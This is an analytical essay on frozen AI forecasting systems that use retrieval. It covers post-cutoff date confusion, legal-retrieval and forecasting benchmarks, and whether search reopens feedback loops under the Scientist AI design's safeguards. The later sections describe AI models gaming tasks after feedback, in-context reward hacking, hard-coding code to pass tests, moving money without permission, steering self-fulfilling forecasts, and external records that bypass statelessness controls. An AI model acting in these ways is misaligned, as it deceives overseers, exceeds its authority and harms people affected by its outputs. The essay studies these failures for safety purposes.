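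The essay *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case. Its author asked Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, and the summary of the model's reasoning described the text as "a purely fictional scenario". The model kept editing, so the user might not have noticed the mistake from the result alone.

These anecdotes are about one company's models and don't show how common the problem is. A plausible explanation is that, in a model's training data, nearly every text set after the cutoff is fiction, speculation or a mistake about the date. A model that has learned this pattern would treat real news as fiction unless it is told how much time has passed.

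In the officeholder example, if the predictor judges that a correct report may be invented, it might treat the report as only twice as likely after a change of office as without one, instead of 50 times. The old holder's chance would then fall from 0.72 to 0.56, when it should fall to 0.05. Stating the current date in the context is an easy precaution, though Karpathy's experience suggests that this alone may not be enough.

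### A test on German statutes

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) measured how well retrieval works when the law has changed since a model's cutoff. They wrote 115 questions about amendments to German statutes that took effect after 1 November 2024 and gave the questions to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data end before that date.

In one question, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination in February 2025, and the landlord replies that only a signed letter counts. That was the law until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since 1 January 2025. A model that applies the old statute correctly will therefore get the question wrong.

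Each model answered unaided, with open web search, and with two forms of retrieval from a curated collection of dated statutes. In both forms, a program took the date of the events from the question and discarded every version of the law that wasn't in force on that date. One form then searched for passages similar to the question, while the other showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose sections. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1 on the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version of the law applied.

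Average scores on these measures were 0.78 to 0.88 with the curated collection and 0.25 to 0.67 with web search. On reasoning and version, the unaided Claude model scored 0.08 to 0.11 and the unaided ChatGPT model scored 0.18 to 0.21.

| Setting | Model | Outcome | Reasoning | Version of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| Unaided | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 0% | 5% |
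| Web search | ChatGPT-5.1 | 47% | 3% | 17% |
| Web search | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63% | 17% | 56% |
| Curated, similar passages | ChatGPT-5.1 | 83% | 50% | 75% |
| Curated, similar passages | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87% | 51% | 70% |
| Curated, table of contents | ChatGPT-5.1 | 83% | 46% | 73% |
| Curated, table of contents | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 50% | 71% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of those right. The unaided ChatGPT model did worse than that, as one would expect if it confidently applied the old law. It never declined to answer, although the instructions told it to decline when it lacked information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

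The curated system's method for finding relevant sections made no significant difference. The date filter mattered much more, since accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed it on a subset of their questions.

Models using web search also did worse on older cases. The experiment included 197 further questions governed by an earlier version of the law, for instance because police had ordered a blood test in March 2017, before an amendment that August. With web search, the models scored about 0.20 to 0.24 higher on cases from the later part of the period than on older ones. Prior and colleagues suspect that search engines favour current versions of a statute even when the question concerns an earlier one. The models showed no significant gap in the other settings.

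The figures for curated retrieval are probably close to the best achievable. The collection contained the right law, the questions gave the relevant dates, and German statutes have exact effective dates. News about a company or a government rarely comes with such precise limits. The automatic grader seems reliable, since its scores agreed closely with a legal expert's on 192 answers. Only about half the answers based on curated retrieval had flawless reasoning, so models did not always apply the correct rule properly when they were given it.

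### Learning in context compared with fine-tuning

Reading a new law may not always produce good legal reasoning, so training on it might seem better. Freezing rules out fine-tuning (further training on new examples), which is the usual way to update a finished model. For isolated facts, however, freezing is less of a limitation than one might expect.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either as fine-tuning examples or as text in the context. They invented the facts so that none could have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

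One test used facts about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The model then had to pick the film's director from four names. It was almost always right when it had all the facts in its context, but after fine-tuning on them it was almost never right, which is much worse than guessing. The training data also contained other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model had learned to produce those names and chose them regardless of the question.

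The advantage of context was smaller in other tests. It was clear for syllogisms (if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C), but moderate for a large network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense names. Context hardly helped when a model learned only which larger group a category belonged to and had to infer the category's properties.

Fine-tuning often did better than putting the facts in context when Lampinen and colleagues enlarged the training data. They had a model read the training facts in its context and write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. This takes more computation during training but adds none when a question arrives.

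Models handle context less well as it gets longer, which limits how many documents it can usefully hold. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents into the context, partly because the documents interfered with one another. Wu and colleagues found that adding four more documents to each question lowered overall accuracy, although it also made the models less likely to adopt an error from one of them.

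Skills are harder than facts to supply in a context. Suppose a country adopts a new voting system after the predictor's training cutoff. The predictor can read the electoral law and learn how votes become seats. But forecasters know from hundreds of past elections how polls tend to miss and how voters respond to incentives, and some of that experience no longer applies. A few retrieved articles may not replace it.

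*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow artificial grammar rules. Fine-tuning worked better on new strings similar to the examples, and the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context learning also depended more on which symbols the language used, even when the rules were the same. In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues found that models learned a skill, an invented procedure resembling calculus, better in context, especially from few examples. Fine-tuning may therefore work better mainly when there are many examples. Both tasks are far simpler than learning to forecast under a new voting system.

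A compromise is to train a small extra memory and leave the main model unchanged. In *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), a model first answers with retrieved evidence in its context. Training then adjusts the extra memory until the same model gives similar answers without the evidence, so it no longer needs to search for every question. This memory overturned 21% fewer of the model's correct answers than one trained to imitate a search. But the memory consists of weights, so for a frozen predictor, training it counts as a new round of training and would have to meet the same conditions as the first.

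### What search adds to forecasts

The experiments so far used questions whose answers could be looked up. The outcome of a forecast isn't known yet, so even a perfect search can return only evidence about it. Several recent papers compare the same models with and without search, and most find that search improves the forecasts.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) used questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tested 12 models with dated research tools, and *Hindcast* (2026) tested nine on past prediction markets. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) covered football matches. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) is mainly about planted fake news, but it first measured small models on 500 questions with unaltered news. The table gives Brier scores, a form of squared error. The scores are comparable only within a row because the questions differ between rows.

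| Source | Forecaster | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster* | its own system | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 |
| *Hindcast* | Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| *LLM-SoccerArena* | average of all models | 0.535 | 0.512 |
| *The Corroboration Illusion* | small Qwen model | 0.159 | 0.250 |

Search helped all 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo* and eight of the nine in *Hindcast*. The gain depended on how much relevant information was available. In *Hindcast*, accuracy typically rose by 14 percentage points on markets with strong news coverage and barely changed on those with none. Football forecasts made two hours before kick-off were hardly better than those made a day before.

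A market price can replace part of the search, because traders have already read the news. In *AIA Forecaster*, giving the system the price without search reduced the error to 0.103, which achieved about 42% of the improvement from search. Search and price together reduced it to 0.075. Markets remain hard to beat. In *Forecast-Dojo*, the market scored 0.498 and the best model scored 0.546, where lower is better.

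Reading news articles made the forecasts of the small Qwen model in the last row worse. The model became slightly better at ranking events by likelihood, but its average forecast rose from 0.33 to 0.49 when only 15% of the events happened. The more articles the search returned, the higher the forecasts went. An exact Bayesian couldn't show this pattern, because its average forecast before reading must equal the average it expects to have afterwards. The small models apparently treated the existence of articles about an event as a sign that it would happen. Instructions that stressed calibration reduced the error to 0.184, which was still worse than not searching.

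More searching isn't necessarily better for large models either. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) had GPT-5.4 first work out which quantities a forecast depended on and then search for those. It made about 12 searches per question and scored 0.080, compared with 24 searches and 0.088 when it searched freely first. The comparison covers only 37 events, so the difference could be chance. Some models also don't always search when they can. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, one model used its search tool in only 48% of the forecasts where it had one.

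Tests on past events can exaggerate the value of search, because the search may return the answer. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) asked models to predict the results of AI experiments from descriptions. An audit found that GPT-5's built-in web search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable. With a restricted search that excluded those papers, GPT-5 improved only modestly and a smaller model did not improve.

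One way to prevent such leaks is to confine the search to a fixed archive of dated documents, which also lets operators control what a frozen predictor reads. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) suggests that this restriction reduces accuracy only a little. All eight models it tested did slightly better with filtered web search than with an archive, but the difference was statistically clear for only one. On 209 of the 233 questions, neither source was consistently better.

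## Whether retrieval reopens the feedback channel

Search makes most frozen predictors more accurate, but it also lets them read about the effects of their own forecasts. That may defeat the purpose of freezing them, depending on which of three processes "feedback" refers to, because retrieval affects each one differently.

### Three kinds of feedback

Suppose that on Sunday a predictor publishes a forecast that a company's shares will fall from 40 to 30. Investors read it and sell, and on Monday the price drops to 33. On Tuesday someone asks for a new forecast, and the predictor's search returns a newspaper article about Sunday's forecast and Monday's drop.

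The drop is at least partly a performative effect. It happens because people read the forecast and trust it, so it would have happened even if the predictor had no search tool. Retrieval doesn't remove this effect, and people may put more trust in a predictor that has retrieved recent news.

When the predictor reads the article on Tuesday, it receives context feedback, which retrieval makes possible. Without search, a frozen predictor would have no information about its Sunday forecast unless a user provided it.

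For training feedback, a person or program would also have to compare the forecast of 30 with the price of 33 and use the error to adjust the weights or choose between versions of the model. Reading the article does neither, so retrieval alone does not reopen this channel.

The performative effect may not be a fault. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. On this view, the danger lies in letting the system choose among answers. If several different answers would each come true once published, the system could learn to pick the one whose outcome it prefers. Heitzig also objects to counterfactual queries, which ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, because the person asking will read it and so won't be in the situation it describes.

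If the real danger is a predictor that prefers some outcomes to others, feedback through the context matters mainly to the extent that it could produce or serve such a preference.

### The argument for retrieval

The case that retrieval is safe in this respect has three premises:

1. A predictor comes to steer outcomes only if training or selection rewards it for the outcomes of its deployed answers.
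2. Retrieval changes the predictor's context, not its weights.
3. Nobody adjusts any other part of the system according to those outcomes.

If all three are true, retrieval gives the predictor no new reason to steer.

The second premise is the easiest to accept, since it follows from what retrieval is. Bengio and colleagues allow their Predictor to use search and other tools on similar grounds, provided that using the tool reduces the error on the current question, the results enter only as information to condition on, and the process does not train the Predictor to steer the world through its tool calls. Imported documents must first go through the same sorting as the training data, so Tuesday's article would enter as a record that a newspaper printed certain claims on a certain date.

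The first premise, about how neural networks acquire aims, and the third, about how people run software, are harder to establish.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

Requirement 3.36 of the Scientist AI design turns the first premise into a rule. It bars the training objective, the procedure that updates the weights, and the choice among saved versions from using any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers.

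The rule covers predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones. Developers therefore may not reward the Predictor even for preventing harm, because that would also give it a stake in the outcome. Instead, a separate filter, the guardrail, prevents harm by checking answers before release.

A fixed dataset makes the rule workable because the records are complete before training starts, so no answer can change them. The training objective, J, measures how far the Predictor is from the exact Bayesian probabilities given those records, and it is zero only if the two match. Training can include a question about 2030, but it scores the answer against what the records imply rather than against what eventually happens.

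Bengio and colleagues also state the idea formally. If two futures are equally probable given everything in the past, swapping their labels should not change how training proceeds, because a process that favoured one would be responding to something other than the evidence.

The main example is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor publishes the chance of an upward move, and any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards any value without ever being wrong. Swapping up and down gives a mirror image of this world, and an invariant predictor has to treat the two alike, so if it forecasts 70% at +3, it must forecast 30% at −3. Steering towards +5 would require a high forecast at both +3 and −3, so invariance rules it out.

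However, steering towards 0 would require 30% at +3 and 70% at −3, which the condition allows. The protection works only against targets that have an equally likely counterpart elsewhere, a limit Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They impose the condition on the training process rather than on every predictor it produces, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors anyway. They also concede that the condition is hard to certify from a model's behaviour.

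### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never rewards steering might still produce a predictor that steers by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this as follows:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define "dangerous", the designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the log-odds of that event compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A predictor is dangerous if, over the whole deployment, the answers that pass this filter still raise the log-odds by more than the designers accept. This total increase is defined using the exact Bayesian probabilities, since a dangerous predictor's own estimates would be unreliable.

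The predictors that random initialisation could produce before training can be sorted into bands, so that those in each band have roughly the same loss under J. R_shell is the largest fraction of any band that is dangerous. C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

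Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell. This bound holds in every band, so it also holds for the average over all of them.

Everything therefore depends on the two factors being small, and nobody can compute either one directly. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users before serious harm occurred. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000. They offer this to illustrate scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

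Neural networks' errors tend not to be independent. For example, GPT-5.1's mistaken rejections of recent academic papers were probably related, since a single bias could account for nearly all of them. A guardrail that consistently underestimated one kind of harm could also make thousands of errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues allow for this problem in their technical appendix, noting that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss.

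The case for a small C_bad rests on Requirement 3.36. If no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, training can concentrate on them only through accidental correlations, for instance if they have unusually large gradients. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes it rather than proving it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many, but it couldn't prove the claim by finding none.

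Another assumption is that even the exact Bayesian predictor, behind its guardrail, would be safe over a whole deployment. Checking answers one at a time doesn't establish this, because many small increases in risk can add up.

The bound also offers little protection against the simplest self-fulfilling forecast. It concerns harms that are very unlikely to arise by chance, but a widely trusted predictor might ruin a company with a single bad number. The guardrail might stop that forecast, but only if the Predictor identified the danger.

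The theorem treats a predictor as a function from questions and contexts to probabilities, so it still applies when the context includes retrieved documents. But retrieval may weaken one of the supporting safeguards. The Predictor is stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current query, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a protection against strategies that need a memory. If the search covers an archive that includes the predictor's past answers, the archive can serve as a memory, even though the predictor itself hasn't changed. This could make coordination between answers easier, though they don't discuss this case.

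### What a model may learn without being rewarded for it

The first premise is too strong as a claim about today's language models, because a model can learn a habit of steering through imitation. Financial archives contain plenty of text by people talking up shares they own. A model that learns to continue such text might do the same, even though nobody rewarded it for moving a price. Bengio and colleagues worry more generally that models trained on human writing will imitate human drives, which is one reason for their communication-act records.

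Many current models also receive reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. Bengio and colleagues object that this rewards answers for their effects on people. Freezing such a model afterwards preserves whatever it learned from the raters. Bengio and colleagues specify that their Predictor would not start from a pretrained language model, so their argument doesn't cover the commercial models that have been shown to benefit from search.

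Even with clean training data, a capable model could work out self-fulfilling answers. It can learn how bank runs happen from history books and economics textbooks. If it also has evidence that investors will read its forecast, it can infer that a forecast of 0 might bankrupt the company. How it uses that inference depends on the objective it learned in training, which archives may not determine.

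Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe several policies that would score equally well on archived questions:

- An oracle could simply report its probabilities, or it could choose whichever report has the best expected score. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of some event makes it 80% likely, and announcing 30% makes it 30% likely. The honest reporter has no preference between the two. The score-maximiser prefers 80%, because the expected squared error is 0.16 instead of 0.21.
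- An oracle could care about accuracy when it makes a forecast, or about accuracy in hindsight. The second kind would use any later opportunity to make an old forecast come true.
- An oracle could treat each question separately, or it could try to maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever get. The second kind would benefit from a world that sends it many easy questions.

In an archive, no answer affects any outcome or any later question, so nothing distinguishes these policies. Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting has an advantage because it is simpler. A score-maximiser has to work out the same probabilities and then do further calculations that never improve its score during training. Still, they doubt that an oracle that ignores all the effects of its answers would arise by default, and they don't know how to train for one.

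*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) is somewhat more optimistic. It suggests that a model trained only on historical data may never learn to account for the effects of its predictions. Such a model could still settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, but which one would depend on details such as its starting point, not on a goal it was trying to achieve.

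According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a model that has never seen data from the future may respond to a request for a text from 2050 by predicting a present-day text that claims to be from 2050, instead of predicting what will be written then. The paper's best guess was that language models of the time mostly did this. Such a model has little need to calculate how readers will react to its answer, but it also forecasts poorly. The paper proposes, as one remedy, training on data in date order, so that the model always has to predict later text from earlier text.

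There is little experimental evidence on which of these policies a network will learn. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small network on forecasts that nobody read, and it never learned to exploit the influence of published ones. This result is consistent with the first premise, but the network had no information about investors, so it could not have computed a self-fulfilling answer.

Bengio and colleagues answer these worries by distinguishing between predicting a consequence and being selected for it. A Predictor may forecast how its answer will affect the market without preferring any result. Training would also include explicit questions about the effects of publishing an answer, and developers could add data from toy situations in which predictions influence outcomes. This would supply some of the cases that historical data lack. If a hidden aim still emerged, it would have to produce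 coordinated errors, which they argue are rare.

Training on toy cases is the most direct proposed answer to underspecification, but it is still only a plan, and behaviour in a toy market may not carry over to a real one. The reply about coordinated errors is only as good as the bound it relies on.

The argument for retrieval also establishes less than it may seem to, because retrieval could give a predictor new opportunities to steer events even if it gives it no new reason to. Suppose training happened to produce an oracle that favors answers that help its old forecasts come true. Without search, it would have no access to the forecast it made on Sunday, but with search it could find on Tuesday that it had forecast 30 and that the price is 33, and then shade its next answer to push the price lower.

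### Frozen weights in a system that learns

The third premise concerns the parts of the system outside the predictor. A deployed forecast depends on which documents the search ranks highest, who or what writes the search queries, and how the instructions are worded. All of these can change in response to results while the predictor's weights stay fixed.

The clearest violation would be a ranker (the program that orders search results) that learns from the errors of live forecasts. In the earlier example, a company's shares trade at 40 and will end the week at 30 or 50 unless the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose that balanced articles lead the frozen predictor to forecast 40, and alarming ones lead it to forecast 0. If investors trust the predictor so much that a forecast of 0 bankrupts the company, the balanced articles produce a squared error of 100 and the alarming ones an error of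 0. A ranker that adjusts itself to reduce the error will learn to show the alarming articles, so the system as a whole learns to bankrupt companies even though the predictor hasn't changed.

This works only if the predictor treats retrieved text as true. That assumption is realistic, because the models that Wu and colleagues tested often replaced correct answers with errors from a document.

Commercial search engines commonly learn from which results people click. This rewards articles that people want to open rather than forecasts that come true, but the clicks can still depend on the predictor's output. If Sunday's forecast worries investors, who then search for news and open the most dramatic stories, the ranker may move those stories up, and the predictor may read them on Tuesday. The likely result is a drift towards whatever attracts attention. This is less direct than learning to bankrupt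 companies, but it still makes the third premise false. An operator who relies on a public search engine usually can't inspect this process or switch it off.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a language model to search. The model writes queries, reads the results and gives an answer, and training rewards it if the answer is right. This is compatible with the third premise if the questions were resolved before training began and the search returns only documents from before each resolution, because the model's answers then can't change the outcomes used to score them. If the reward comes from live forecasts that people have read, the reward is ordinary training feedback. Bengio and colleagues say that any learned component that chooses tool calls should be judged by how much it improves J, not by its effect on the world.

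People can introduce the same feedback by hand. A team might try 20 versions of the instructions for a month and keep the one with the best live record. Suppose that one in a million possible versions leads to forecasts that steer outcomes. The winner can be one of these only if at least one of the 20 is, so the chance is at most 20 in a million. If the team then writes 20 variations on the winner and repeats the process, each round can multiply the chance by up to 20. After four rounds the limit is 160,000 in a million, or 16%. The real figure would probably be far lower, but the effect of repeated selection can build up even when each round seems harmless.

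| Part of the system | Compatible with the third premise | Breaks the third premise |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the predictor | Chosen on a fixed dataset | Chosen on its live record |
| Search ranker | Trained on archived relevance ratings, then frozen | Tuned on live forecast errors, or on clicks that forecasts influence |
| Query-writing model | Rewarded on past questions with dated documents | Rewarded on published forecasts |
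| Instructions | Compared on past questions | Compared on live forecasts |
| Document collection | Admits sources by a fixed rule | Drops sources after forecasts based on them fail |

Requirement 3.36 explicitly covers the first row of the table. Most of the other parts belong to what Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, the code that surrounds the Predictor and decides what to release. Under Requirement 5.19, selection in the Scaffold must follow explicit, audited criteria. The examples of acceptable criteria include calibration on the training dataset, fixed test suites and predicted harm. Live forecast error isn't among them, but the list isn't presented as complete, so a team that tuned its instructions on live results might think it was following the rules. A safer rule would apply the ban on consequence-dependent signals to every part that can affect a forecast.

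A ban like that has drawbacks, because a ranker tuned only on archives will go out of date, and operators will want to remove sources they find unreliable. Operators can measure live accuracy without breaking the third premise, but it is difficult to act on the measurement without breaking it. Even withdrawing a predictor with a poor record weakly selects for predictors whose forecasts come true, though few operators would keep a failing predictor in service to avoid this.

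### When a predictor reads its own forecast

Even if nobody tunes anything on live results, the predictor can still get Sunday's forecast back by retrieving an article published on Tuesday. Requirement 3.28 of the Scientist AI design is relevant here because it covers the running system as well as training.

The requirement has two parts. First, the Predictor must learn to predict what would happen if its published answer took a particular value. Bengio and colleagues write this with the operator do(), which marks a value as set from outside instead of observed. Second, the system may simulate chains of events that include deployed predictions and use these simulations to update the Predictor, but no signal may flow back to the Predictor through the deployed predictions themselves. "Update" here covers changes to the weights in training and changes to the predictions at run time.

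*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains why a model shouldn't treat its own output as ordinary evidence. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it concludes that the prize is certainly in box 1, although the chance is still one half.

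The solution is to treat the choice as an intervention. The model can then use its action as evidence about what happens afterwards, but not about what was already in the box. As Ortega and colleagues put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." Heitzig equates the rule in the Scientist AI design with their method, and adds that the distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its own answers. A capable predictor that reads about a forecast may well model where it came from, so the distinction is likely to matter for retrieval.

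In the share forecast example, suppose the predictor thinks there is a 50% chance that the company was already in serious trouble last week. If an independent analyst is four times as likely to forecast a fall when a company is in trouble as when it isn't, reading the analyst's forecast of a fall should raise the probability to 80%. Reading the predictor's own earlier forecast should leave it at 50%, provided that the forecast came from information the predictor still has. If Sunday's search found documents that Tuesday's search missed, the old forecast contains some new information, but retrieving the documents again would be better.

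Monday's drop is a real effect, and the predictor can learn from it if it accounts for its own influence. Suppose the probability that the company was in trouble started at 50%, and that, with the forecast published, a drop had a 90% chance if the company was in trouble and a 75% chance if it was sound. The drop then raises the probability of trouble to only about 55%. If the chances of a drop without a published forecast would have been 60% and 20%, a predictor that did not account for this influence would use those figures and arrive at 75%.

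Bengio and colleagues don't say whether reading such an article breaches Requirement 3.28, so any answer is an inference from their text. The second part of the requirement concerns simulated events, and a newspaper article is an observation, so on a literal reading there is no breach. A remark that follows the requirement seems stricter, because it allows observed consequences of deployment to enter only as records in an enlarged dataset for a later training run. An exact Bayesian draws the same conclusions from a document in its context as from one in its dataset, so a search that returned the article on Tuesday would immediately have the effect that the remark reserves for the next version. However, when Bengio and colleagues discuss tool use, they allow newly imported documents once they have been sorted, and make no exception for documents that mention the Predictor.

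Under the interpretation that best fits the rule's purpose, the predictor may read the old forecast. It breaches the rule if the forecast changes its view of something the forecast couldn't have caused, such as the state of the company's accounts last week. That would feed a deployed prediction back into a later one at run time, even though the weights hadn't changed. The predictor could still learn from Monday's drop, as long as it took its own influence into account. It therefore has to recognise its own forecasts, which it may be unable to do if an article repeats the figure of 30 without saying where it came from.

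## How a frozen model can react to the results of its own outputs

Current language models learn from the text in their context as well as through training, so a predictor might still learn from the consequences of its answers even if its weights are fixed and nobody selects anything. The argument that retrieval is safe overlooks this possibility because it rests on the assumption that a predictor learns to steer outcomes only through training or selection.

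### Learning from scores without changing the weights

A model's weights can store a procedure for learning. Suppose a gambler has two slot machines, one that pays out 20% of the time and one that pays out 80%, and follows a written rule: play each machine ten times, then keep to the one that has paid out more often. The gambler wins about half of the first 20 rounds and about 80% of the rest. This improvement comes from the growing record of results, since the rule stays the same.

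In-context learning is similar. A model adapts its answer to examples in its context, which can include its own earlier answers and their scores. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, normally changes the weights *w*:

new w = update(old w, answer, score)

In-context reinforcement learning leaves *w* alone and adds each answer and score to a record that the model reads before its next attempt:

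next answer = f_w(question, record)

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Laskin and colleagues trained a network on many problems like the gambler's and then froze it. The network still improved with practice on new problems whose best choices were the opposite of those in training, so it can't simply have memorised good choices.

Song and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models can do the same. After each attempt at a task, a program added the model's answer and a number labelled "Reward" to the context. The model then tried again, with instructions either to try something different or to give its best answer based on the highest-scoring attempts.

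One task was to make 24 from four given numbers by arithmetic. With a record of its earlier attempts and their scores, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems at least once in 50 attempts per problem. Without the record, it solved 49%, even though a perfect checker picked the best attempt. The scores came from GPT-4.1's own judgement of each step, so the model improved without outside information about which answers were right.

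Another experiment is closer to a frozen predictor's situation. Song and colleagues asked a model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training cutoff, and told it only how much each attempt overlapped with the real abstract. Its attempts kept improving for 200 rounds, while other methods soon levelled off. A score can therefore give a model information about recent events even if nobody shows it the events.

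Performance dropped when Song and colleagues removed the scores or kept only the last three attempts in the context. But on one set of competition mathematics problems, a Qwen model solved 80% with scores and 83% when it revised its answers in response to its own written criticism. The best-performing versions all included instructions to use high-scoring attempts, so the experiments are good evidence that a frozen model can follow scores when asked, but weaker evidence that it would do so unasked.

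### When the score leaves something out

A model that learns from a score can exploit the score's omission of something people care about, getting a high score instead of doing the intended task. This is called reward hacking. It can happen during training, but the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that it can also happen after deployment, as a model with fixed parameters adapts to feedback in its context.

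Pan, Jones and colleagues gave an early, clear demonstration of in-context reward hacking in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). They distinguish two ways it arises. In output refinement, a model repeatedly revises a piece of work in response to feedback. In policy refinement, it changes its general approach, for instance by taking actions it had avoided before.

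In one study of output refinement, a model wrote social media posts meant to attract engagement. It saw its earlier posts and the engagement each had received, then wrote new versions. Engagement rose over the rounds, but so did the posts' toxicity, which nobody had requested. The same study's example of policy refinement is a model that tries to pay an invoice, gets an error message because the account holds too little money, and then moves money from another account without permission.

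Testing a model once on a fixed list of questions would miss both problems, because they appear only after the model receives feedback. The posts experiment also closely resembles retrieval, since a search tool could give a model its old posts and the public's reactions to them.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) measured how much repeated feedback can increase models' tendency to game a task. When models could reflect on feedback and try again within one context, the share that gamed the task at some point rose from just above 0% to as much as 97%. Some of the strategies they found never appeared in 10,000 single attempts without feedback.

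The feedback must have led the models to strategies they would almost never have tried otherwise, because extra attempts alone can't explain the result. If a strategy never appears in 10,000 attempts, its true rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, so ten independent attempts would find it at most about 0.3% of the time. More capable models tended to find these strategies in fewer steps, so greater ability can't be expected to fix this weakness.

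### Following faulty feedback

A model may also follow feedback that is wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *COBALT* while developing a cheaper way to train models to write programs over several attempts. Their method collects earlier attempts and their test results, then uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write the next program after reading part of such a record. In effect, this trains the model to respond to feedback in its context.

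The experiment used 184 programming problems, with the expected results of two tests swapped in each. If the task were to double a number, for instance, the altered tests might require 3 to give 10 and 5 to give 6. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed, either correct or altered.

All six models tested got worse over eight rounds of revision, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were leading models in 2025. Most lost the greatest share of accuracy in the first revision. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit the latest result, then change it back when a correct test appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved from round to round when all the tests were correct.

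Chen and colleagues then counted the cases in which a model had changed its program to fit an incorrect test. They used GPT-5 to classify these cases, and its labels matched their own on 47 of 50 examples.

| Model | Before training | After training with COBALT | After training that included false tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

A forecaster trained only for accuracy could easily make some of these errors, so they are hard to attribute to the pursuit of a high score. A failed test is normally good evidence that a program is wrong, and in most models the most frequent error was to reinterpret the problem so that the incorrect test made sense. Wu and colleagues saw a very similar error when models replaced their correct answers with mistakes from a document.

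In hard coding, by contrast, the model adds a line that returns the required result for one particular input. This passes the test but doesn't show how the model understands the problem. In Qwen3 8B, these cases rose from 73 to 435 after training. The trained model solved more problems under ordinary conditions, 57% against 47%, and so had more correct programs to spoil, but that difference is too small to explain a sixfold increase. Training that rewarded passing tests probably made the model more likely to fit its code to any test it was shown.

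When the training data included false tests, the number of hard-coded cases fell to 15. Before freezing a predictor, developers could similarly include unreliable reports of its track record in the training data. This may have a drawback, because the Qwen model trained this way did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, apparently because it had become more reluctant to accept correct feedback.

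### No memory inside, but a record outside

This can happen to a predictor only if its context contains its earlier answers or their results. Bengio and colleagues seem to prevent this by making their Predictor stateless, with no writable memory that lasts between queries.

Retrieved documents are part of the context, however, and someone may have written them in response to an earlier answer. In the share example, where a forecast on Sunday leads investors to sell on Monday, the two forecasts are

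Sunday: a₁ = Q(y₁ | x₁)

Tuesday: a₂ = Q(y₂ | x₂, an article reporting a₁ and Monday's fall)

The function Q is the same on both days and still meets the definition of statelessness. But the second answer depends on the first, because a newspaper recorded the first answer and the search retrieved it.

Journalists and investors create this external memory as a side effect of writing about forecasts, and any later search may find it. It is less reliable than a computer's own memory, because people misquote forecasts and search programs miss articles. But it is also harder to remove, because an operator can delete a private log of past answers but not other people's copies on the public web.

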